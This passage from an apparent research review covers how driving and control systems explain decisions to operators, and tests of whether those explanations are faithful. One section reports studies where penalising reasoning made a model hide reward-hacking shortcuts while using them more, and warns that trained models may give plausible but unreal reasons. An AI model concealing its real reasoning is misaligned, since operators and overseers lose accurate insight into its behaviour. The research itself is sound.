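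NVIDIA built its own dataset of 700,000 video segments for Alpamayo-R1 after finding three faults in the explanations in earlier datasets. Some were vague, such as "be cautious", some cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, and others gave causes that came after the action, because the annotator had seen the whole video. NVIDIA's procedure starts from a moment about half a second before the driver reacts. The annotator lists possible causes using only the two seconds before that moment, uses the next six seconds to identify the decision, and then writes a sentence linking the decision to its cause. People annotated about a tenth of the data, and the language model GPT-5 annotated the rest.

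This keeps future events out of the explanation, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 could know what the recorded driver was thinking, so the model learns what a careful observer would say about the driving.

One of NVIDIA's labelling rules also fits badly with the remote assistant's work. NVIDIA tells annotators to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, to a red light further on. If a lorry had stopped ahead, a model that learned this rule would give the lorry as its reason for stopping. The assistant can already see the lorry, but needs to know whether it has stopped for a traffic light.

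*CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that represents each scene as a diagram of causes. A diagram can show, for example, that the car stopped because a van stopped, and that the van stopped because of a stop sign. The diagrams also show when each action began and ended, and they distinguish causes from possible influences.

Human experts spent between half an hour and two hours annotating each 20-second clip, so the 2,066 clips took between 1,000 and 4,100 hours. The dataset is much smaller than NVIDIA's 700,000 segments, and its main use is checking models' reasoning. Researchers usually have another language model grade free-text reasoning, which introduces that model's biases. With CASCADE, software can compare a model's claims with the human annotations one link at a time. Schmalfuss and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, propose checking automatically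 generated labels in the same way, and warn that such labels frequently contradict the scene.

A model with a perfect score on CASCADE would agree with careful observers about the traffic. It could still be driving for other reasons.

### How people word driving explanations

Human explanations can at least show how to phrase a message. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,392 explanations from BDD-X. They had language models sort the explanations into 32 driving contexts, then looked for the words and sentence structures typical of each. To find distinctive words, they compared how often a word appeared in one context with how often it appeared in all the others, adjusting the comparison to keep rare words from dominating.

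| Context | Distinctive words | Example of a common structure |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | turn, left, right | "The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green" |
| Obeying a traffic signal | light, red, green, stopped | "The car stops at the red light" |
| Meeting a pedestrian | pedestrian, crossing, crosswalk, walking | "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross" |

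Most explanations follow the same pattern: the car, what it does, where, and sometimes why. The form of the reason varies. In the first example, it has its own clause. In the second, the place where the car stops is also the reason, so a "because" would add nothing. In the third, the reason is a purpose.

Explanations of planned manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a turn, tend to contain several phrases, while explanations of sudden ones, such as avoiding an obstacle, are usually a single short clause. Zadeh and colleagues suggest that explanation systems could therefore use a small set of templates and fill in the details. A template would also prevent a language model from adding an unsupported remark such as "Continue forward safely".

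The sorting was less certain than the headline result suggests. The models' labels matched 91.45% of the labels on which two human annotators had independently agreed, but 60.22% of those the annotators had settled together after first disagreeing. Many explanations mention more than one reason, and people can differ over which is the main one.

The study also doesn't show that these wordings help an operator. The annotators weren't supervising a vehicle, and the average explanation has 13.8 words. At the reading speed assumed earlier, an explanation of that length takes over three seconds to read, which is too long for a safety driver in an emergency.

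Another problem is that much of BDD-X consists of explanations about following other vehicles, obeying signals and keeping to the speed limit, while road closures and altered traffic layouts are among its rarest contexts. In Waymo's example, a remote assistant has to interpret unusual cones. A model trained on BDD-X would therefore get the least training in explaining some of the scenes that operators most need explained.

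### A language model that runs other tools

In the remaining approach, a language model translates the operator's question into instructions for software that analyses the controller, then puts the results into words. This approach doesn't rely on human explanations of driving.

To answer the question about the lorry, the language model could have the software rerun the planner, changing one input each time. The planner still chooses to pass with the hazard lights off, but it chooses to wait if the lorry has been still for only ten seconds. The language model can then report, "Passing because the lorry has been still for 40 seconds. The hazard lights made no difference." This answer is true and comes from an experiment on the planner rather than from a view of the road.

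In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for an industrial controller. The controller sets the voltage of two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the lower two tanks at target levels. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward.

TalkToAgent divides the work among five copies of the language model GPT-4.1, each with different instructions. A coordinator chooses the analysis tool and an explainer interprets its output. If a question requires new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests fixes.

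The tools answer three types of question. The first is which measurements most influenced an action. When asked about a moment 4,020 seconds into the simulation, the system gave the gap between tank 2's level and its target as the main influence on pump 1. This came from a method called DeepSHAP, which assigns each input a share of the difference between the controller's output and its average output.

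The second type concerns what the controller is trying to achieve. The software simulates what happens next and splits the expected reward by goal and by time:

Q = expected value of Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ

Here rₜ,ₖ is the reward at time step t for goal k, such as keeping tank 1 at its target. The discount factor γ, set to 0.9, gives later rewards less weight. When asked about the long run, the system replied that the controller was prioritizing tank 2 and would balance its goals later.

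The third type asks what would happen if the controller did something else. The user can specify a voltage, describe a different control rule, or simply ask for more cautious behaviour. For the last of these, the language model chooses a number α and the software smooths the controller's actions:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (controller's voltage − previous new voltage)

Suppose the previous voltage was 5, the controller now outputs 8, and α is 0.3. The cautious version applies 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9. The software simulates the effect on the tanks, and the explainer compares it with the real controller's result.

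Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator ten times on 90 questions they had generated themselves, which are likely to be more clear-cut than real operators' questions. The coordinator chose the right type of analysis 97.5% of the time when its prompt included a few examples, and 96.6% without them. With examples, the smallest model they tried was right 88.7% of the time. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

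Writing new control rules was harder. The system had up to ten attempts at each rule, and without the debugger it often repeated the same programming error. The debugger reduced both attempts and failures. A rule can still run without errors and be wrong, and the evaluator that checks for this is also a language model.

A tool's errors can also carry over into the explanation. Kim and colleagues found and corrected an error in their DeepSHAP code. The correction slightly changed the figures and the answers based on them, though they say their main conclusions still hold. But the explainer had also turned the faulty figures into fluent text, and a user would have had no way to tell that the figures were wrong.

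The language model can also report correct results selectively. One user asked why the controller didn't take the opposite action to prevent tank 1's level from briefly moving away from its target before moving towards it. Kim and colleagues interpret the simulation as showing that the opposite action immediately reduced this effect in tank 1 but worsened it in tank 2. In the published answer, the model reports only that the opposite action made things worse in both tanks. This overall verdict is right, but it omits the benefit the user was asking about. Showing the plots beside the text, as TalkToAgent does, gives an expert a chance to notice the omission.

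This arrangement needs much more access than a narrator does, because TalkToAgent must be able to run the controller's network and a simulator of the tanks. For a delivery vehicle, the simulator would also have to predict how other drivers would respond if the vehicle waited, and a wrong prediction would make the comparison wrong. Even with a perfect simulator, the tools show how the controller responds to its inputs, but not what in its training made it respond that way.

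Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and didn't test them with operators. They report the number of attempts, not the time taken, but each answer needs at least two calls to a language model with an analysis in between. That is too slow for a safety driver and awkward for an assistant who has 30 seconds to make four decisions. The delivery vehicle could save time by running the most likely comparison, passing versus waiting, during the 40 seconds it spends behind the lorry, so the answer is ready when it sends the request.

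## Checking that an explanation gives the system's real reasons

In the lorry example, rerunning the planner with the hazard lights off showed that the lights had not affected its choice. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester likewise changes one possible cause, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the action changes. Such tests are particularly important for written reasoning in driving models, because the model writes the reasoning before the trajectory and people naturally assume that the reasoning caused the trajectory.

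### Reasoning that helps without explaining

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Learning to describe traffic might teach a model to notice pedestrians, and it would still notice them whatever it wrote. Alpamayo-R1 left the road less often than a version trained only on trajectories, which is evidence that its reasoning is functional but not that it is faithful.

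Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning by comparing an Alpamayo model's output on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator compared each version's reasoning with the camera image, and judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

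The trained version's sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator preferred its reasoning. But it also improved in some scenes where neither version's reasoning fitted the image, and in some where the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. When the two versions' reasoning was of similar quality, the gains in distance along the road were similar whether or not the reasoning fitted the image.

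Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right, since splitting 200 scenes into several categories leaves few in each. The comparison suggests that training can improve a model's driving in ways that don't show up in its text. It can't show whether the text influenced the trajectory in any given scene, because nobody changed the text.

### Five consistency checks

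Foutter and colleagues also trained a planner of their own to write its reasoning in fixed stages. If it drove the delivery vehicle, the chain might look like this:

1. **Observation:** the camera image and the vehicle's recent movement.
2. **Scene description:** "A lorry with its hazard lights on is blocking the lane. The oncoming lane is clear."
3. **Justification:** "The lorry is unlikely to move soon, so the vehicle needs to go round it."
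4. **Manoeuvre:** a label from a fixed list, such as "out-of-lane nudge left".
5. **Trajectory:** 24 positions covering the next six seconds.

Five checks compare pairs of stages.

| Stages compared | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Observation and scene description | The image shows no lorry |
| Scene description and justification | The description puts the lorry in another lane |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is "lane keeping" |
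| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The trajectory never leaves the lane |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for slowing down, but the trajectory speeds up |

The last check skips a stage because a trajectory might match a broad label such as "nudge left" and still contradict the justification. Each check scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the product of the five scores is 1 only if the reasoning passes every check.

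Under the paper's strict definition of faithfulness, each stage must depend only on the stage before it. For example, changing the manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right" would have to produce a right turn. If a planner works this way, its justification should follow from its scene description, and its trajectory from its manoeuvre. A contradiction therefore suggests that some stage did not depend on the one before it, which is why Foutter and colleagues call passing the checks a necessary condition for faithfulness.

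The reasoning can pass all five checks without giving the real reason, because the planner still has the image when it generates the trajectory. Suppose the lorry's driver has put a traffic cone on the road behind it. The planner could decide to pass because of the cone but generate a sensible account of the hazard lights. It would pass the checks because the account would fit the image and the trajectory would fit the account.

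The proof that the checks are necessary assumes that every stage follows sensibly from the one before, so it doesn't cover a truthful account of a mistake. Suppose a planner mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian, and stops. The explanation gives the real reason but fails the first check because there is no pedestrian. Operators badly need truthful accounts of such mistakes. In the CW-Net cone test, "approaching stopped vehicle" was useful to the driver even though no vehicle was there.

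### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning a model had written for a scene, then had the model generate a new trajectory from the edited text and the original images.

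Any change of wording might disturb the trajectory a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each piece of reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of the edit = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

"Movement" here is the average distance between the new trajectory and the original one. If reversing the decision moved the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect would be 0.6 metres.

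The table gives the average effects, in metres, for three of the models on the same set of driving events. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
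| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's trajectory moved most when its reasoning text was deleted and much less when the text was changed to give a different decision. The presence of text seems to affect the trajectory more than its content does, so the reasoning looks more functional than faithful. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but changing the decision moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. The images may already lead this model to the trajectory its text describes, in which case the text affects the trajectory only when it conflicts with the images.

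Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving, partly because even the largest effect of changing the decision in the text was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh, because a car that correctly responded to its edited reasoning by passing an obstacle on the other side might move only a metre or two, far less than a car with blanked cameras. The average distances also don't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction specified in the new text.

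In a simpler test that needs no editing, the researchers took scenes where a model had written that it would move left or right and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. On one dataset, AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

Some of the Alpamayo mismatches may come from bends in the road. The test judged direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, so a car that moved half a metre left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as going right. Foutter and colleagues warned their AI judge about this. Bends would affect small nudges more than turns at junctions, and both quoted examples of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches began as nudges. A fairer test would measure movement relative to the lane.

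Agreement between text and action is not enough to show that the text gives the system's real reasons. AutoVLA's trajectory usually matches its text, so it would do well on the manoeuvre-and-trajectory check. But changing the decision in the text has a fairly small effect on the trajectory, so it would do poorly on an editing test.

A car may also respond weakly to edited text because it is driving well. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" while the pedestrian is still in front of the car, the car should stop anyway. An assessor should therefore use edits that favour another reasonable action, such as waiting behind a lorry instead of passing it.

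### Removing objects from the image

Editing the text tests whether it affects the trajectory. An assessor can test whether an object mentioned in the text matters by removing that object from the camera images and running the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this for 425 objects mentioned in text from AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They used image-editing software that also erases shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left clues such as the glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

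The models' new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present, which is encouraging because it suggests that the text responds to the scene. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

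Asking another vision-language model to confirm that the object is gone would be risky. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), one such model judged photographs from which an editor had removed an essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar. After reasoning about an edited photograph, the model correctly reported the missing part only 29% of the time, compared with 98% for human annotators. A simple classifier could tell most edited photographs from originals using the model's internal numbers, so those numbers contained information about the edits that the model's answers often left out.

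Removing only the objects named in a model's explanation can miss whatever else influenced the model. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed every object they could detect, one at a time, from 210 street scenes, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They gave each image to Alpamayo 1 and measured how far its average trajectory moved when the object was removed. Their audit shows which objects affected the trajectory, but it doesn't test any explanation because they didn't examine the model's written reasoning.

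Many of the averages make sense. Removing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.66 metres on average, and removing a car moved it by 0.35. Removing a traffic light moved it by 0.48 metres, although traffic lights take up little of the image. Removing a red light had about three times the effect of removing a green one.

The results for individual scenes were odder. A pedestrian who had already crossed the road sometimes had more influence than one stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. An operator who saw only a sensible explanation about the car ahead would have no reason to suspect this.

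Some of these oddities may be noise. The researchers ran the audit three times with different random seeds, which set the model's random starting point. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there across the runs. The researchers also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, much less than the model normally receives. They report no comparison with a harmless edit, such as repainting an empty patch of road, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the tennis racket and how much from the editing.

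Panda and colleagues also point out that removing one reason for an action might not change the action if the remaining reasons are sufficient. For example, a car may stop because there is a person on the crossing and two traffic lights are red. It might still stop for the lights if the person were removed, so an assessor who removed only the person could wrongly conclude that the person was not a reason for stopping.

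### A procedure an assessor could follow

An assessor can combine these tests as follows:

1. Collect scenes in which the model gives the same kind of reason, and decide in advance what counts as a change of action.
2. Run each scene several times without changing it, to see how much the action varies by chance.
3. Edit the stated reason to support another reasonable action. Compare the result with that of a paraphrase.
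4. Remove the cited object or detail and let the model write new reasoning. Record both the text and the action.
5. Change objects the model didn't cite, including some that might plausibly matter and some that shouldn't.
6. Remove possible causes together in case one makes up for the absence of another.
7. Repeat each test across scenes and random seeds.

In this invented case, a vision-language-action model drives the delivery vehicle. When the vehicle passes a stopped lorry, the model usually outputs the reason "Passing because the lorry's hazard lights are on". The assessor finds 40 recorded scenes with this output. In each scene, there is a cone on the road behind the lorry, and the model plans a path across the centre line. The assessor runs each test five times per scene and counts the scene as changed if the path stays on the vehicle's side of the line in at least three runs.

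| Change | Scenes in which the action changed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None, new random seeds only | 1 |
| Reason paraphrased | 2 |
| Reason changed to "Waiting because the lorry is queueing" | 7 |
| Litter bin on the pavement removed | 2 |
| Whole lorry removed | 39 |
| Hazard lights switched off | 4 |
| Cone removed | 23 |
| Lights switched off and cone removed | 31 |

Changing the stated reason altered the action in only five more scenes than paraphrasing it did, so the reason has at most a modest influence on the action. Switching off the lights altered the action in two more scenes than removing the irrelevant litter bin did, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the cone altered the action in 21 more scenes than removing the bin did, so the cone, which never appeared in the model's explanations, has a large influence.

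Removing both the lights and the cone changed the model's decision in eight more scenes than removing the cone alone, which suggests that the lights sometimes lead the model to pass when there is no cone.

Suppose also that the model stopped mentioning the lights in 38 of the 40 scenes with the lights off. An assessor who checked only the text would conclude that the lights were the reason, even though the vehicle still passed in 36 scenes. The test has to change only the detail given as the reason. Removing the whole lorry would also mislead the assessor, because the vehicle would have nothing to pass whether or not the lights were its reason.

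The remote assistant would expect the vehicle to pass any lorry with its hazard lights on, but without a cone, the vehicle would wait in more than half of these scenes. A better message would be "Passing because there is a cone behind the lorry", and the assessor would need to test that explanation on new scenes.

The editing step doesn't apply to a separate narrator, but removing objects can still show whether the narrator has named the right cause.

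### Training a model on its explanations

An obvious remedy for poor reasons is to train the model to give better ones. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that a piece of reasoning passes each of the five checks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled its 40,000 training examples, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the check. For the check on the justification, Gemini was told to compare it with the camera image instead of the scene description, so the labels don't directly test whether the justification is consistent with that description.

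They then used Pinocchio to train their planner by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = −(average distance from the human driver's trajectory) + Σ log pᵢ + format score

where pᵢ is Pinocchio's probability that check i passes, and the format score penalises badly structured output. The logarithm makes a single clear contradiction costly. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the middle term is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.01, the term drops to about −5.

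The researchers compared this planner with others that started from the same model but had different rewards. They trained the planners on scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward during training | Reasoning that passed all five checks | Average distance from the human trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to reference reasoning and driving | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
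| Distance and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper reports these as 4% and 18% gains in faithfulness, but they are percentage-point differences in consistency. Gemini judged the results, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, so it was in effect trained to match the judgments of the model that evaluated it. Its advantage came from the checks involving the trajectory, while the planner trained on reference reasoning did better at describing the scene and justifying its actions from the image.

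The paper also reports a 1.6-fold gain in responsiveness to counterfactual scenes. Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 real scenes and then judged whether each model's reasoning and trajectory responded appropriately and consistently. The Pinocchio-trained planner succeeded in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The planner's trajectory responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes but its reasoning in only about 12, so it must sometimes have reacted without giving the hazard as its reason.

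The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to write consistent text without acting on it. It can earn a high reward by computing its trajectory from the image and then writing an explanation that matches.

Foutter and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their work. They reply that the checks can't certify how the model made its decision but still filter out reasoning that contradicts the scene or the action. They also argue that checking every stage leaves less room for invented reasons than comparing only the final manoeuvre with the text, and they offer the added hazards as a test of whether the reasoning affects behaviour.

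The first part of the reply is sound, since an operator is better off without a message that contradicts what the vehicle is about to do. But the hazard test doesn't answer the objection. A model could detect the fire, brake because of it, and separately generate text saying it was braking for the fire. It would pass the test whether or not the text influenced the braking.

Evidence from outside driving makes the objection more worrying. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure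 on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

Pinocchio's reward is different, because it doesn't penalise a model merely for reporting something undesirable. But it does penalise reasons that the scene doesn't support, even when they are the real ones. A planner that slowed down because it mistook a shadow for a pedestrian would score better if it attributed the slowing to a junction ahead. The training could therefore teach it to leave out of its explanations the perception errors that an operator most needs to know about.

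Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully solve the problem. In simple experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model's final answers for mentioning a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning (its chain of thought, or "CoT"). By analogy, training a vehicle's messages to sound reassuring might also remove information from the reasoning that engineers read.

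Training a model on explanations can also change how it drives. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), models trained on text about what would have happened in different circumstances consistently made fewer sideways manoeuvres than models trained without it. An assessor therefore needs to retest a model's driving after any change to how it explains itself.

Running the editing test before and after training would answer the objection most directly. Foutter and colleagues used a related test as a training reward. One planner scored higher if its trajectory became less likely when software replaced its reasoning with reasoning for a different manoeuvre. It passed all five checks 43.9% of the time, hardly more often than the planner trained on distance alone. But the checks measure consistency, so they could have missed an improvement in how much the trajectory depended on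 the reasoning. The published results don't include an editing test of the finished planners.

The two Alpamayo models allow a partial comparison because they share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory responded to all three kinds of edit that changed the decision, while Alpamayo-R1's responded strongly to only one. However, Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction predicted where it went no better than Alpamayo-R1's did. If NVIDIA used its reward for agreement between text and trajectory on Alpamayo-1.5, the training seems to have increased the text's influence on the trajectory without making the text a reliable description of the action.

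## Choosing between language and other forms of explanation

Editing a model's text or removing objects from its images can help test whether an explanation gives the real reason for an action, but not whether a sentence is the best way to convey that reason. The delivery vehicle could instead show its remote assistant a coloured camera image, a clip from an earlier trip or a graph. The assistant might understand one of these faster than a sentence, or doubt it more readily when it is wrong.

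### Five alternatives to a sentence

Suppose this time that the delivery vehicle's controller learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and delay.

A saliency map colours in the regions of a single camera image that most influenced the controller's decision. Some methods calculate how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each region, while others add noise to one region at a time and measure the effect. The map might colour a lorry red, but it wouldn't show what about the lorry mattered, such as its lights or how long it had stood there.

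Saliency maps may not show what the network relied on. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites tests in which many maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights, so those maps can't have depended on what the network had learned. It also cites driving systems whose maps sometimes highlighted road edges that the controller never used.

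To produce a similar-episode clip, software searches recordings of the controller's past behaviour for a close match to the current scene and plays what the controller did next. The assistant might see the vehicle wait behind a bin lorry and then cross the centre line. The clip shows what the controller actually did, but the assistant has to work out why. The explanation also depends on a good match. *ProtoX* (2022), which explains actions by comparing scenes with typical ones, warns that people may dismiss a match that looks nothing like the current scene. It still gives more weight to matching the situation than the appearance, because that leads people to think about what two different-looking scenes have in common.

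A forecast of future reward starts from the scene and a possible action. Many controllers score each action by its total expected reward, discounted for delay. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split that score into the reward expected at each step. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95:

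up: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3.26 = 3.26

down: 0 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

The separate figures show why the drone goes down, which the totals alone don't. Both routes offer 4 points, but the coins arrive sooner. Software can present these figures as a graph or in words.

Producing the forecasts requires retraining the controller with one output for each future step. Towers and colleagues did this for controllers that play Atari video games, with 40 steps and a last output for everything later. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the retrained controllers played about as well as the originals. These controllers choose actions by adding up the forecasts into scores, so the forecasts are part of the decision. Other controllers use such scores only during training, so forecasts would reveal less about how they choose actions.

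A counterfactual scene is also generated from the current scene and decision, but it shows a slightly altered situation in which the controller would have acted differently. In the lorry example, it might show the same street with a van approaching, where the vehicle waits. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of generating such scenes for a controller that moves hire bikes between five docking stations. One way was to train a network to alter scenes, which took around 16 hours. The trained network then generated each scene in less than a millisecond, but 18% of the scenes were impossible because they broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

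The other three methods searched for situations that the controller could reach. All their scenes were possible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds, too long for an assistant who has to reply within 30. One method searches forward for events that could still change the decision. Another searches backward for what would have had to be different earlier, which would suit an investigation the next day.

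To fit a decision tree, software records what the controller does in many situations and builds a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to the same actions. One branch might be "Has the vehicle ahead been still for more than 40 seconds?" followed by "Is the oncoming lane clear?" and then "Pass". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works that fit a tree to an existing controller and 10 in which the tree is itself the controller. The difference matters to an operator because a fitted tree imitates the controller, and where the two disagree, the tree gives a rule that the controller doesn't follow. A tree small enough to read will probably disagree with the controller more often than a large one.

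Other forms of explanation can also help produce explanations in language. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits decision trees to the behaviour of simulated rescue robots and pairs them with explanations from a language model. The explanations can then draw on a record of what the robots do, though they inherit any mistakes in the tree.

### Identifying a goal in Ms. Pac-Man

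The researchers who developed the reward forecasts later tested them against other forms of explanation. For Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the question was whether people could tell what a controller was trying to achieve. ("XRL" is short for explainable reinforcement learning.)

They used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four controllers with different goals:

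- eat dots
- eat energy pills and blue ghosts
- survive as long as possible
- lose a life as quickly as possible

The 100 participants saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of one controller's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the controller was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each form of explanation, making 400 answers per form. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

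| Form | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-episode clip | Video of what the controller did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Words and a figure giving the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | A description of the next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The game screen with the most influential parts highlighted | 22.5% | 3.23 |

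The low score for next-action text shows only that a single move reveals little about a goal, since a controller might turn left while pursuing any of the four goals. None of the text came from a multimodal model, which could have described much more after watching the controller play.

Clips were the only form of explanation that did clearly better than chance for every goal, with scores ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. Participants had the most trouble with goals that lead to similar behaviour. For example, a controller seeking energy pills also eats many dots on the way.

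The reward forecasts came second because of one goal. The controller trying to lose a life was the only one that received negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs, and 50.5% did. For the other three goals, participants who saw the forecasts did little better than guessing. Next-action text did best on survival, at 46.5%, but participants who saw this text picked survival more than any other goal, whatever the right answer was, which would have raised the survival score even if the text had been uninformative.

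Saliency maps consistently misled participants about the controller's goal. For every goal, their most common answer was wrong. When the goal was to lose a life, for example, they most often said it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people choose the goal that would have made them look at the highlighted parts, which works only if the network relies on the same parts a person would. A simpler problem is that a highlighted ghost fits both the goal of being caught and the goal of escaping, because the controller needs the ghosts' positions for either one.

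Random errors would have left the scores near 25% with no pattern. An operator who consistently draws the wrong conclusion from a map may be worse off than one who has no map. On other tasks, maps have had little effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), people estimated ages from photographs with help from a model. Seeing the model's estimate made them more accurate, but adding a saliency map made no significant difference to their accuracy or trust, even when the map was random.

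Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding of the next-action text almost as highly as their understanding of the clips, but they answered only about half as many questions correctly with the text. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the text, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

The study had no attention checks after the opening questions, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The choice of question probably matters more, because a question about long-term goals favours a clip, which shows many moves, over a saliency map, which shows the influences on only one. Someone who wants to know whether the vehicle has noticed a particular cyclist would learn little from a clip of another street. The result is therefore most relevant to operators who are getting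 to know a machine.

### Status messages and decision trees in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that measured how explanations affected a team's work. It had people build an 89-piece house in the video game Minecraft with a software teammate. The teammate gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

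The teammate chose its actions using small decision trees the researchers wrote by hand. Each tree had two levels of questions and four possible outcomes. Participants saw either no explanation, a short status phrase giving the tree's outcome, or the whole tree with the current path highlighted. In every condition, they could also see the game from the teammate's point of view.

In one study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions to test the three levels of situation awareness. Neither explanation improved people's perception of the scene, presumably because they could already see it. Both improved their understanding of how the teammate made decisions, but only the full tree significantly improved their predictions of what the teammate would do.

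In the other study, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house with the teammate. All had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone.

| | Effect on the time taken to build the house |
|---|---|
| Novices, status phrase | Significantly faster than with no explanation or the full tree |
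| Novices, full tree | No benefit over no explanation |
| Experts, either explanation | Significantly slower than with no explanation |
| Experts, extra tree showing how the teammate guessed what they were doing | Significantly slower than with the teammate's own tree alone |

The full tree improved people's predictions the most when they only had to watch, but it didn't help anyone build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative teammate, so the time they spent reading the display was wasted. Both novices and experts still rated the teammate as more intelligent when it showed the full tree.

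These results are a reason for caution, but a study of 30 people in two groups is too small to establish a general rule. The researchers also divided participants into novices and experts only after noticing two clusters in their solo building times. The conditions were ideal for a tree, because it was the real controller and had only four outcomes. A tree fitted to a learned driving controller would be larger or less accurate, and quite possibly both.

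### Text from language models against other forms

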